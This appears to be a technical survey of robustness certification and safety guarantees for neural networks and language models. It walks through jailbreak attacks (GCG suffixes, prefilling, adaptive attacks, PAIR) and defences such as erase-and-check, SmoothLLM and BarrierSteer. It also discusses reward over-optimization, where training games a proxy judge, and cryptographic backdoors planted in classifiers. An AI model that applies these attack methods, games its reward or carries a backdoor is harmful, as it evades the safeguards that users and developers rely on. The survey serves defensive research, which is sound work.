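*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) describes a customer who accepts untrusted networks only if a verifier declares them robust, and an attacker who deliberately builds floating-point errors into a network to hide its non-robust behaviour from the verifier. It also shows that someone who can modify a network's weights or architecture can make the verifier CROWN give wrong results. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) extends such attacks to randomized smoothing. In a network from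 an honest developer, rounding errors are usually small and matter mainly when a score is close to the decision boundary.

The most direct fix is to include rounding in the proof, which requires modelling the arithmetic of both the verifier and the deployed network. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* uses interval arithmetic to do this for linear models and exact certificates. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses rounding for Lipschitz bounds. Quantized networks avoid the rounding problem because they compute with integers.

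Lipschitz certificates have another numerical weakness because they assume L is known. A 32-block LipNeXt multiplies by 96 orthogonal matrices, three per block. If every matrix stretched some direction by 0.1% and these errors lined up, L would be 1.10 instead of 1, and the true guarantee would be 9% smaller than stated. Training uses approximations that cause small errors of this kind, so Hu and colleagues restore orthogonality to within rounding error after every pass through the data.

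Rounding also complicates the search for counterexamples. Earlier editions of the verification competition accepted inputs that exceeded the stated limits by no more than a small tolerance. One tool could then prove a property while another refuted it, and the rules could count both as correct. In 2026 the organizers required inputs to respect the limits exactly and computed the outputs with one fixed program. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases may still give different results in other software.

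Verifiers can also contain ordinary programming errors. Across the 3,373 problems of the competition's main track, the organizers penalized NeuralSAT 94 times, nnenum 58 times and the winner, α,β-CROWN, once. Some of these penalties were for refutations without a valid counterexample, not for false proofs. Vibecheck, which finished second, received no penalties, although its developers had Claude Code, an AI coding tool, write it in two months.

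Some false proofs may go unnoticed. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems on the CIFAR-10 vision transformers, while no other tool reported more than 123. ACT may be right, but the designers of these problems had removed images for which they could find a successful attack, so a counterexample would be unlikely to expose a false proof. The organizers' long-term goal is to require every verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check, so that users would need to trust only the checker.

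### The smoothed classifier and its base

Randomized smoothing certifies the classifier g, which returns the label that the network f most often gives to noisy copies of a picture. It does not certify f itself. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of about 28, so practically none of the noisy copies is near the original picture. The network f could therefore mislabel the picture and everything within distance 1.16 of it, while g still returns the right label with a valid certified radius of 1.16. A developer who certifies g but deploys f to save computation has no guarantee.

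Running the vote takes time and reduces accuracy. In the 2019 experiments on ImageNet, certifying one picture with 100,000 samples took 110 seconds. A prediction without a certificate needed only 100 samples and 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of the pictures because the vote was too close. With 10,000 samples, it abstained on 1%. More noise allows larger certified radii but hides more of the picture. Accuracy without an attack fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1, even with base classifiers trained on noisy pictures.

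An attacker can exploit the abstentions. Just inside the certified radius, label A may have barely more than half the votes, so the system often cannot tell which label is ahead and gives no answer. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which A keeps a clear lead. In the example with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, requiring at least 60% of the votes reduces the radius from 1.16 to 0.5 × (2.33 − 0.25), or about 1.04.

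In a Lipschitz-bounded network, the certified function is the network that runs, so there is no distinction between f and g. But certified accuracy is lower. On ImageNet at length 1, LipNeXt reached 22.4% in 2026, while smoothing had reached 37% in 2019, though on a sample of 500 pictures and with its small chance of error. The approach is also hard to apply to transformers, the architecture behind language models, because dot-product attention has no Lipschitz constant. Some variants of attention do have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

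## Certificates and probability bounds for language models

A certificate for an image classifier needs a set of small changes and a label that should stay the same, and neither is easy to define for language models. Their input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The number of changed tokens is a poor measure of the change in meaning, because adding "not" can reverse a request and a paraphrase can replace every token without changing the meaning. An attacker also has no reason to keep the changes small, since they don't have to escape human notice. No formula defines "harmful", so researchers leave that decision to a judge, which may be a list of forbidden words, another model or a person, and prove statements about the judge's decisions.

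### Erasing what an attacker may have added

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a harmful request despite its safety training. One common kind adds a suffix of apparently random text, which an algorithm such as GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) finds by searching for tokens that make the model comply. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents a defense against such suffixes called erase-and-check. The procedure runs a safety filter on the full prompt, then removes up to d tokens one at a time from the end, running the filter on what remains after each removal. If the filter flags any version, the system rejects the prompt.

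If an attacker appends at most d tokens to a request P, one of the shortened versions the filter checks is P itself. So if the filter flags P, the system rejects the attacked prompt too. With d = 20 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 21 calls to the filter cover about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes. The filter alone doesn't provide this protection. A filter based on DistilBERT, a small text classifier, accepted every harmful prompt with a 20-token GCG suffix.

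The certified accuracy equals the filter's accuracy on clean harmful prompts. On AdvBench, a filter that prompts Llama 2 flagged 92% of 520 harmful prompts, and the DistilBERT filter flagged all 120 test prompts. An attacker can get the other 8% past the Llama 2 filter without any suffix. An attacker can also reword a request until the filter accepts it. The theorem does not cover this attack, because the reworded request counts as a new clean prompt. It also does not cover deleted or replaced words, or additions longer than d tokens.

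The procedure is much slower when it must cover more general attacks. For an attacked prompt of 50 tokens and d = 20, it checks 20 shortened versions if the addition must be at the end, 810 if it may be one block anywhere, and about 10¹⁴ if the added tokens may be scattered. With the DistilBERT filter, checking for up to six scattered tokens already took 28 seconds per prompt.

Every extra check is also another chance to reject a harmless prompt. For example, removing the last four words of the photography question "How do I shoot a person in soft evening light?" leaves "How do I shoot a person", which a filter may flag as harmful. If each of 21 checks wrongly flagged a harmless text 1% of the time, independently of the others, the system would reject 19% of harmless prompts. The actual rate can be lower, because real errors are correlated and Kumar and colleagues trained the DistilBERT filter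 to accept shortened harmless prompts. In their tests on harmless prompts written by ChatGPT, the suffix version accepted at least 97% with either filter. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, nevertheless describe erase-and-check as prone to refusing harmless requests. Both can be true if real users' questions are more ambiguous than the test prompts.

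### Voting over damaged copies

Changing a tenth of the characters in a GCG suffix usually makes it fail. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) bases a defense on this. The defense makes N copies of a prompt, changes a random q% of the characters in each and runs the model on every copy. A judge labels each answer as a jailbreak or not, and the defense returns an answer whose label matches the majority.

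The idea comes from randomized smoothing for images, but SmoothLLM's guarantee, unlike the image certificate, needs an assumption about the attack. The attack must be k-unstable, meaning that it fails exactly when at least k characters of the suffix have changed. If a single copy defeats the attack with probability s, the vote does so with probability

sum over t from N/2 to N of C(N, t) · sᵗ(1 − s)^(N−t),

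where N is even and C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N.

The result is very sensitive to k. The attacked prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. With q = 10%, SmoothLLM changes 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. For k = 8, one copy has a 78% chance of defeating the attack, and a vote of ten copies has a 99% chance. For k = 12, the chances fall to about 9% for one copy and less than 0.1% for the vote. Because the vote follows the majority, adding copies makes the defence worse when each copy succeeds less than half the time.

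Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna, both with seven billion parameters. The attacks' success rate fell roughly exponentially with the number of changed characters but did not reach zero. For GCG on Llama 2, their fitted curve for scattered changes was

success rate = 0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

and with contiguous changes the curve levelled off at about 4%. They call the original assumption overly conservative, but an assumption that is too strong about the attack's weakness makes the guarantee too optimistic.

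Under their replacement, (k, ε)-instability, an attack succeeds with probability at most ε after k or more changes. On the fitted curve, ε = 0.05 requires k = 6. Their example has a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix and q = 10%. With those values of k and ε, a single copy defeats the attack at least 93% of the time, and by the formula a vote of ten copies defeats it more than 99.9% of the time.

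However, the curve is an average over many suffixes, whereas the definition applies to each suffix separately. Suppose 5% of suffixes survive all changes and the other 95% never survive six changes. The average attack success rate after six changes is then 5%, as required, but SmoothLLM fails every time against the robust suffixes, and an attacker can search for them. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume an attacker who does not adapt to the defence, and say their fitted values may not apply to other models or attacks.

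Lin and colleagues drop the assumption about characters and require only that s is large enough. By Hoeffding's inequality, a vote of N copies succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε if

s ≥ ½ + √(ln(1/ε)/(2N)).

This bound is only a sufficient condition, although the paper calls it tight and presents it as a requirement. For N = 10 and ε = 0.01 it requires s = 0.98, whereas the exact formula gives a probability of about 99% at s = 0.78. The paper also derives how much of the prompt to change by assuming that s grows at least in proportion to q, and it calls the factor a Lipschitz constant. A Lipschitz constant only limits how fast s can change and doesn't guarantee that s grows, so the developer has to measure s for each attack.

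SmoothLLM's measured results are better than its theory. Without a defence, GCG attacks succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. With more than six copies and scattered changes, SmoothLLM reduced both rates below 1%. A version of GCG adapted to the defence was no more successful. SmoothLLM only halved the success rate of PAIR on Vicuna and GPT-4, since PAIR uses persuasion in ordinary language and has no fragile suffix to disrupt. SmoothLLM also lowered Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, from 76.7% to 70.3% with 20 copies and q = 5%.

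### Counting harmful answers

Sampling requires no assumption about how attacks fail. Language models choose tokens at random, so a fixed prompt has some probability p of producing a harmful answer. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds p by running the model n times on the prompt, counting the harmful answers and computing a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval (1934).

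For a confidence of 1 − α, the interval's upper end is the value of p at which a count as low as the observed one would have a probability of only α/2. The lower end is the value at which a count as high as the observed one would be equally unlikely. If all n answers are harmless, the lower end is zero. The probability of that outcome is (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives

upper end = 1 − (α/2)^(1/n).

With 1,000 harmless answers and 99% confidence, the upper bound is 1 − 0.005^(1/1,000), or about 0.53%. The model could still give about 5,300 harmful answers per million. At that rate, an attacker who sent the prompt 1,000 times would have a 99.5% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 5.3 million harmless answers in a row. If one of the 1,000 answers were harmful, the interval would be 0.0005% to 0.74%.

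The same formula applies to tests of a safety filter. The DistilBERT filter caught all 120 harmful test prompts, but at 95% confidence it might still miss up to 3% of such prompts.

The interval is valid only if the answers are independent and produced under fixed settings. In an example from Nazeri and colleagues, a model gave no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0, where the choice of tokens is more random. A bound measured at one temperature therefore does not apply at another. It also covers only the exact prompt tested, so a developer has to repeat the test if a user adds a word.

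### Searching the tree of possible answers

When a harm is rare, ordinary sampling usually finds no examples of it, so the lower bound on its probability stays at zero. Nazeri and colleagues instead search the tree of possible answers. Each branch adds a token, and the probability of an answer is the product of the token probabilities along its path. Suppose a model begins an answer with "Sure" 2% of the time, and a tenth of those answers continue with a forbidden instruction. Then the probability of a harmful answer is at least 0.2%, whatever the rest of the tree contains.

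To find such branches, the algorithm averages the model's internal activations over examples of harmful answers and over examples of harmless ones, and takes the difference as a "harmful" direction. It then expands the partial answers that are both probable and well aligned with this direction. If the direction is misleading, the search finds less and the lower bound is smaller but still valid.

| Model and request | Sampling, 95% interval | Lower bound from the tree |
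|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, explosives | 0 to 28% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Llama-3.2-3B, explosives | 0 to 4.9% | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama-3.2-3B, hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi | 0 to 9.2% | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Llama-3.2-3B, robbing a bank | 0 to 10% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |

The table shows the highest tree bound for each request and the sampling interval at the same settings. Both methods had a budget of 1,000 tokens, enough for only a few dozen complete answers, so the intervals are wide. For Llama and explosives, the true probability could lie anywhere in a range whose upper end is about 80,000 times its lower end.

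A positive lower bound proves that the model can produce an answer the judge classifies as harmful. A lower bound cannot prove that the model is safe, because even a bound of zero may only mean that the search missed harmful answers. Subtracting the total probability of known harmless answers from one would give an upper bound, but individual answers are too improbable for this to work well. For example, an answer of 128 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, has a probability of about one in 700,000.

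Some positive lower bounds are too small to matter in practice. One of the bounds for Phi-4 was 4 × 10⁻³⁴, and no realistic number of users would see an answer with that probability. A useful proof that a model is unsafe requires a lower bound above a probability that the developer considers unacceptable.

The proof also assumes that once an answer becomes harmful, it stays harmful whatever follows. This is true by definition for the word lists used as judges in most of the experiments. It may not hold for a classifier or a person, whose verdict may change if the next sentence explains that the instruction is wrong. Word lists can also misjudge answers. On the Wi-Fi question, an answer counted as harmful if it mentioned Scapy, a general-purpose networking library, even when it warned that hacking is illegal.

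### From one prompt to a distribution

Bounds for single prompts give little assurance, even when combined. A developer could sample 1,000 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and find all million harmless. To hold for all these prompts at once with 99% confidence, the upper bound on each prompt's probability of a harmful answer has to rise from 0.53% to 1.2%, and it still doesn't cover any other prompt. The usual alternative is to draw prompts at random from a distribution and bound the share that produce harmful answers.

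*BEAVER* (2025) combines both levels. It computes deterministic bounds for each prompt, so sampling error arises only from the choice of prompts, and then applies a Clopper–Pearson interval to the number of risky prompts. Using 300 prompts per task, it found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in a privacy test were risky for each of five models. This is also a proof of danger, because it is a lower bound on the risky share.

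Kang, Chen and Li (2026) aim for an upper bound in *C-SafeGen*. After each claim in an answer, roughly a sentence, a guardrail model estimates how likely the text is to be unsafe. If the risk is too high, the system discards the claim and generates another. The developer runs the system on N calibration prompts, averages the guardrail's risk scores and adds a margin. The formula for the margin comes from conformal risk control, a family of methods that use errors on calibration data to bound future errors.

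According to the main theorem as printed, a new answer's risk stays below the bound with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof uses Hoeffding's and Bentkus's inequalities, which bound the mean risk over all prompts, not the risk of a single answer. Suppose 10% of answers have a risk of 1 and the rest have a risk of 0. With N = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and an average calibration risk of 10%, the bound is about 12%. The mean risk is below this bound, but 10% of answers exceed it, twice the 5% that the printed theorem allows.

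Conformal methods require calibration and deployment data to be exchangeable, which means that any reordering of the combined data is equally probable. The proof in *C-SafeGen* makes the slightly stronger assumption that the data are independent draws from one distribution. Attackers break both conditions when they study the finished system and choose prompts that work against it. If a tenth of deployment prompts came from a new attack that always succeeded, the bound of 12% would have to rise to about 21%, and the mean risk for an attacker who sent only those prompts would be 100%.

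Kang and colleagues included GCG attacks in their tests, and all the configurations they certified for a risk of 10% stayed below that level. They acknowledge that new kinds of queries or attacks at deployment may compromise safety.

They also claim, incorrectly, that regenerating claims one at a time yields exactly the model's original distribution restricted to answers the guardrail accepts. Suppose an answer begins with A or B, each half the time. Every continuation of A is acceptable, but only a tenth of those after B are, so one in eleven acceptable answers should begin with B. The algorithm instead keeps B and regenerates what follows until the guardrail accepts it, so half of its answers begin with B. It therefore overproduces openings that tend to lead to unacceptable text, which matters if the guardrail sometimes misses harmful text. The risk bound is unaffected because calibration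 uses the answers the algorithm actually produces.

### Barriers inside the model

Control engineers keep robots within safe limits with barrier functions. A barrier b is positive in the safe region and negative outside. If h is the state of the system and u its velocity, the controller enforces

∇b(h) · u + c·b(h) ≥ 0,

where c is a positive constant. Near the boundary b may then fall only slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all, so a system that starts inside stays inside.

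*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a language model's hidden state, the vector of internal activations from which the model computes the next token. Its method, BarrierSteer, uses hidden states from safe and unsafe answers to train small neural networks as barriers. When a hidden state falls outside the learned safe region, the method makes the smallest correction that satisfies the inequality.

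The accompanying theorem assumes that each jump from one token to the next is small enough for a first-order approximation. It guarantees that each update to a state outside the safe region multiplies the violation by at most e^(−c). In the main experiments c was 0.01, so the guaranteed reduction is about 1% per token. Halving a violation could therefore take 69 tokens, which is more than enough for a model to give a dangerous instruction.

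The paper says that it gives no strict worst-case guarantee for generated text, because its theorem concerns hidden states, not text, and is useful only if the learned barriers capture the intended notion of safety. Such classifiers do not fully capture it. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) reports test accuracies between 84% and 97% for an earlier method of this kind and two comparable neural networks. Even a perfect classifier of hidden states would not guarantee safe text, because the model still samples its tokens at random.

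The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded before and after Tran, Verma and colleagues added BarrierSteer. They trained the barriers on answers to the nine known attacks but not on answers to the adaptive attack, which targets the defended model.

| Model | Nine known attacks | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5%, then 0.0% | 70%, then 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2%, then 0.8% | 74%, then 20% |
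| Llama-2-7B | 6.1%, then 1.3% | 72%, then 2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9%, then 0.7% | 62%, then 25% |

The known attacks almost stopped working, even on harmful requests absent from training. The adaptive attack still worked on about half of the requests to Gemma. Raising c to 1 on Qwen reduced the adaptive attack's success rate to 3%, but the model then refused 77% of the harmless prompts in a test of excessive caution, and its MMLU score fell from 56% to 38%. Even at c = 0.01, steering reduced Qwen's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 25% to 13%.

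### What the guarantees cover

The methods differ most in the set of prompts for which their guarantees hold.

| Method | Holds for | Statement | Judge of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-check | all additions of up to d tokens to a flagged prompt | the system rejects the prompt | safety filter for prompts |
| SmoothLLM | one attacked prompt, if the attack is fragile | the vote probably defeats the attack | keyword search or a model |
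| Clopper–Pearson | one prompt | harm is at most this probable | word list, classifier or person |
| Generation tree | one prompt | harm is at least this probable | word list, classifier or person |
| C-SafeGen | a distribution of prompts | mean risk is below a bound | guardrail model |
| BarrierSteer | one hidden state, locally | the violation shrinks | classifier of hidden states |
| Domain certification | all prompts | off-topic answers are improbable | definition of the topic |

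*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren et al., 2025) introduces domain certification for models with a narrow task, such as customer support. It bounds the probability of answers outside that task, even for adversarial prompts. Restricting a model's outputs makes it easier to give a guarantee that holds for all prompts. In the extreme case, a support bot that can only choose among 500 approved answers will never give any other, whatever the prompt. But an on-topic answer can still do harm, as when a pharmacy's assistant recommends the wrong dose.

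All of these results depend on the judge's accuracy. In *C-SafeGen*, the guardrail that removes unsafe claims also scores the finished answers, so unsafe text that it misses passes both times and lowers the measured risk. A judge can also label harmless text unsafe. Robey, Wong and colleagues found that heavily damaged prompts often led a model to reply that the question made no sense, and that several common judges count this reply as a jailbreak.

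Developers can measure a judge's errors if they have reliable labels. Suppose sampling shows that a judge flags at most 0.53% of a model's answers to a prompt. If the judge misses a fifth of the harmful answers, as many as 0.66% of the answers may be harmful.

*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies Clopper–Pearson bounds to a judge, a language model that follows a written instruction for detecting malicious prompts. Developers usually try many instructions and keep the best, which may have scored well by chance, so the method divides the permitted chance of a wrong bound among all the candidates. If the judge misses none of 1,000 malicious test prompts, its miss rate is below 0.30% for a single instruction and below 0.76% for the best of 100, with 95% confidence. These bounds apply only to malicious prompts like those in the test, and they depend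 on how those prompts were labelled.

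## From a low training objective to safe behaviour

Even if a developer's loss meets every assumption of a convergence theorem and training reaches the global minimum, the model can still behave dangerously. The objective may reward the wrong thing, or safe and unsafe models may reach the same minimum. Changing the model's behaviour in the situations that matter for safety may also do nothing to lower the loss.

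### When the score rises and quality falls

People cannot rate every answer a model gives during training, so developers let a learned reward model or judge stand in for them. Researchers call this stand-in the proxy. In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton tested what happens when training pushes hard on a proxy. A large "gold" reward model played the part of the human raters, and smaller proxies learned from its labels. As optimization went on, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. This is reward over-optimization. For a system that samples n answers and returns the one the proxy scores highest, they fitted the gain in gold score as

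gain = d(a − bd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on the proxy. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gain peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. At d = 4 it is back to zero.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found the same pattern with language models as judges of short stories. They trained a writing model with four billion parameters on the verdicts of a judge of the same size. Between steps 320 and 460, the writer's Elo rating under that judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating under a larger gold judge fell from 803 to 501. On the usual Elo scale, the training judge would pick the later version's story over the earlier version's about 72% of the time, and the gold judge would do so about 15% of the time.

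A more accurate proxy did not reliably produce better writers. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of stories than judges that answered directly, but the direct judges produced better writers in seven of eight matched comparisons. The gold judge is only a model, and it agreed with rankings based on Reddit votes for 79% of held-out pairs. A smaller follow-up with another judge was inconclusive.

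Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, report similar curves for rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge checks one by one. They trained models on medical and science questions and had a stronger gold judge grade the answers on separate benchmarks. The last column shows runs in which each training step ignored about half of the criteria, chosen at random.

| Task and model size | Best gold score | Gold score, steps 400–600 | Training reward, steps 400–600 | Gold score with dropout, steps 400–600 |
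|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 98.0 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 96.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 97.2 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8B | 67.5 | 50.4 | 94.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4B | 63.2 | 41.6 | 96.2 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7B | 50.3 | 34.4 | 92.7 | 37.8 |

The training reward and the gold score come from different questions as well as different judges, which explains part of the gap. However, the training judge also graded the benchmark answers, and for the largest medical model, its score on them kept rising to 72% after the gold score peaked at step 240. A constant bias in either judge could not make one score fall while the other rose, but a change in the gold judge's errors during training could. A developer who relied on convergence to choose a model would have kept the one from step 600 instead of the better one from step 240.

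Optimizing an imperfect proxy does not always reduce the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that always overstates the true reward by the same constant. This proxy still ranks all answers correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring one does no harm. The damage comes from errors that favour particular kinds of answer, because optimization selects for those answers.

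The amount of preference data also sets a limit that no optimizer can overcome. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a simplified model in which the gold rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s. They prove that M comparisons can raise the average gold reward by at most

s√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

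where K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 0.01, the limit from 300,000 comparisons is 4.2s, and a thousand times as many comparisons raise it only to 5.6s. Moving the model further from its starting point soon brings no possible benefit. In their experiments, in which a gold model with 70 billion parameters supplied the labels, the best achievable reward did grow roughly like √(log M).

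According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model, degrade in a similar way when training moves far from the starting model. In methods that do use one, retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before.

### Different models with the same loss

Even an objective that measures the right thing usually covers only some situations. A training problem is underspecified if many models do equally well on it but behave differently elsewhere.

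Suppose a model refuses a request with probability σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ − 4), where x₁ is 1 if the request contains the word "bomb", x₂ is 1 if the intent is dangerous, and each is 0 otherwise. In the training data x₁ and x₂ are always equal, so the loss depends only on the sum w₁ + w₂. The weights (8, 0) and (0, 8) therefore have the same loss, and both refuse 98% of the dangerous training requests and 2% of the harmless ones. The first model refuses only 2% of dangerous requests that avoid the word "bomb", while the second refuses 98%. The first model also refuses 98% of harmless questions about bath bombs.

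In this example, gradient descent always changes both weights by the same amount, so w₁ − w₂ stays constant. The starting weights alone determine which solution training reaches, and no convergence theorem about the loss can distinguish between these solutions.

Experiments show the same effect in real networks. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary test pairs, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs whose second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

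These copies had similar accuracy, which does not guarantee similar losses. In 2023, Hong Liu and colleagues used simplified data sets to produce language models that had the same pre-training loss but performed differently on later tasks. One way they did this was to continue training after the loss had stopped falling. Models in flatter regions of the loss did better on the later tasks.

The differences can also concern safety and stay hidden until a later stage of training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took a partly trained model with a billion parameters and trained copies of it on 500 million more tokens, one on web text and another on text about harmful requests and how to criticize unsafe answers. They then gave both copies identical instruction tuning, which included refusal examples. Afterwards, the copies differed by only about one percentage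 point on refusal, general ability and instruction following.

The researchers next trained both copies with DPO on the same data about helpfulness. The refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 32.2 percentage points in the web copy and 24.0 in the safety copy. Reinforcement learning on arithmetic, which both copies learned equally well, also lowered the rate, by 16.9 points in the web copy and 6.1 in the safety copy.

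The difference in lost refusals shrank to about half a point when Lu and colleagues started from a model that had been trained on four trillion tokens. The safety copy also refused more harmless requests, and a separate classifier showed at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were. The experiment is better evidence that tests can miss a difference between models than it is that safety text late in training makes a model safer.

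Repeating pre-training with a different random seed also changes behaviour. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that two models failed to refuse nearly the same prompts when they shared a pre-training run (a correlation of 0.98), but the overlap was smaller when only the random seed of pre-training differed (0.81). Their models had at most a billion parameters, and scale may reduce such differences. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) report that the output probabilities of larger models become more similar again late in training, while those of smaller models never do. But that result is an average over ordinary text, which rarely contains jailbreaks.

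Similar refusals can also have different internal causes. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three training methods on three language models and found that the method changed how the model computes a refusal. No method did all three of these things: spread refusal over many components, preserve general ability, and allow small, targeted corrections.

### Where the gradient vanishes

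Safety training can also leave parts of a model's behaviour unchanged. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "Sure, here is how", and lets the model continue. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer. Once an attacker has supplied those tokens, the model often continues much as it would have before safety training.

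Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, derives this from the gradient of the objective

λ · (average harm) + KL(π ‖ π₀),

where λ sets the weight on harm and π₀ is the model before safety training. A judge gives each complete answer a harm score between 0 and 1. Let hₜ be the expected score of the complete answer, given its first t tokens. Young proves that

gradient of average harm = sum over t of E[Cov(hₜ, ∇log π(yₜ | earlier tokens))],

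where yₜ is the token at position t.

The proof starts from the standard identity that the gradient of average harm is the average of the harm score times ∇log π(y), where y is the whole answer. The logarithm splits into one term per token, and Young splits the harm score into the change in expected harm that each token causes. For the logarithm's term at a given position, changes caused by earlier tokens are already fixed and contribute nothing on average, and changes caused by later tokens average to zero, so only the change caused by the token at that position remains.

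If the first k tokens determine the harm score, hₜ does not depend on the choice of any later token. The covariance is then zero, so the harm term gives no gradient at those later positions. Young calls the smallest such k the harm horizon and concludes that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, however well they are optimized.

The formula requires only a differentiable model that produces one token at a time and a judge whose score depends only on the output. It does not need convexity, an exact inner solution or a simple policy class. A developer can therefore use this optimization theorem to learn, before training, that more steps will not supply a missing signal.

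An example shows how the theorem works and where the conclusion goes too far. Suppose a model starts its answer to a harmful request with "Sure" half the time and "Sorry" the other half. After "Sure", it gives the requested instructions 99.9% of the time and otherwise withdraws the offer. If the judge counts every answer that starts with "Sure" as harmful, what the model writes after "Sure" doesn't affect the score and so receives no gradient.

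If the judge reads the whole answer, the gradient of average harm is about 0.25 with respect to the log-odds of the first word, but only 0.0005 for the later choice. Suppose gradient descent with very small steps lowers average harm until "Sure" has a probability of one in a million. The probability that the model withdraws after "Sure" then rises only from 0.1% to 0.1015%. An attacker who supplies "Sure" still gets the instructions 99.9% of the time.

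In this second case, however, better optimization would help. With the KL term added and λ = 10, the model at the exact minimum of the objective withdraws 96% of the time after "Sure". But a developer would hardly notice if training stopped short of that minimum. A shallow model that withdraws only 0.1% of the time has an objective just 0.001 above the minimum, compared with a starting value of about 5, and its remaining gradient is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, so it would pass any usual test of convergence.

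The exact theorem therefore covers fewer cases than Young's conclusion suggests. A language model gives every continuation some probability, so the judge's score is strictly settled only if no continuation, including a refusal, could change it. If a later refusal could change the score, the gradient is small but not zero. Young's bound for this case shows that the gradient at a position shrinks with the square root of the variance in harm that the position explains.

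A language model uses the same weights at every position, so training on the first tokens also changes its predictions at later positions. Young acknowledges this and proves that, beyond the horizon, such changes are uncorrelated with expected harm. But this follows from the definition of the horizon, since expected harm no longer varies there. The proof does not rule out that real models learn some recovery by accident. Young proposes measuring how often safety-trained models recover at different positions, but reports no experiments.

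The analysis also suggests a remedy, which is to add a penalty μ whenever the model fails to produce a recovery token, such as "Sorry", after a harmful beginning. With equal weight on all positions, the best probability of recovery beyond the horizon is

σ(log(p₀/(1 − p₀)) + μ),

where p₀ is the probability before safety training. With p₀ = 0.1% and μ = 10, this is again 96%, but the training now includes the harmful beginnings that the model would seldom produce itself. The penalty is another proxy, though. Young lists "I" among the recovery tokens, and a model can write "I" and then comply.

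Qi and colleagues had already tested a similar remedy by training on examples in which a refusal follows a harmful beginning. This reduced the success rate of attacks that supplied between 5 and 40 tokens to Llama-2-7B-Chat from 42–57% to less than 5%. More training on the old objective would not have been expected to produce the reduction that came from changing the training data.

### Backdoors that no efficient test finds

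A malicious developer can exploit the gap between objective and behaviour by planting a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets someone with a secret key change a model's answer by slightly altering the input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, anyone who trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that no efficient test detects.

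Goldwasser and colleagues' most general method for planting a backdoor works on any classifier. It uses digital signatures, which are easy to check but practically impossible to forge without the secret key. Someone without that key cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, so the two have practically the same accuracy on new data. They also show how such a backdoor can survive further training by gradient descent.

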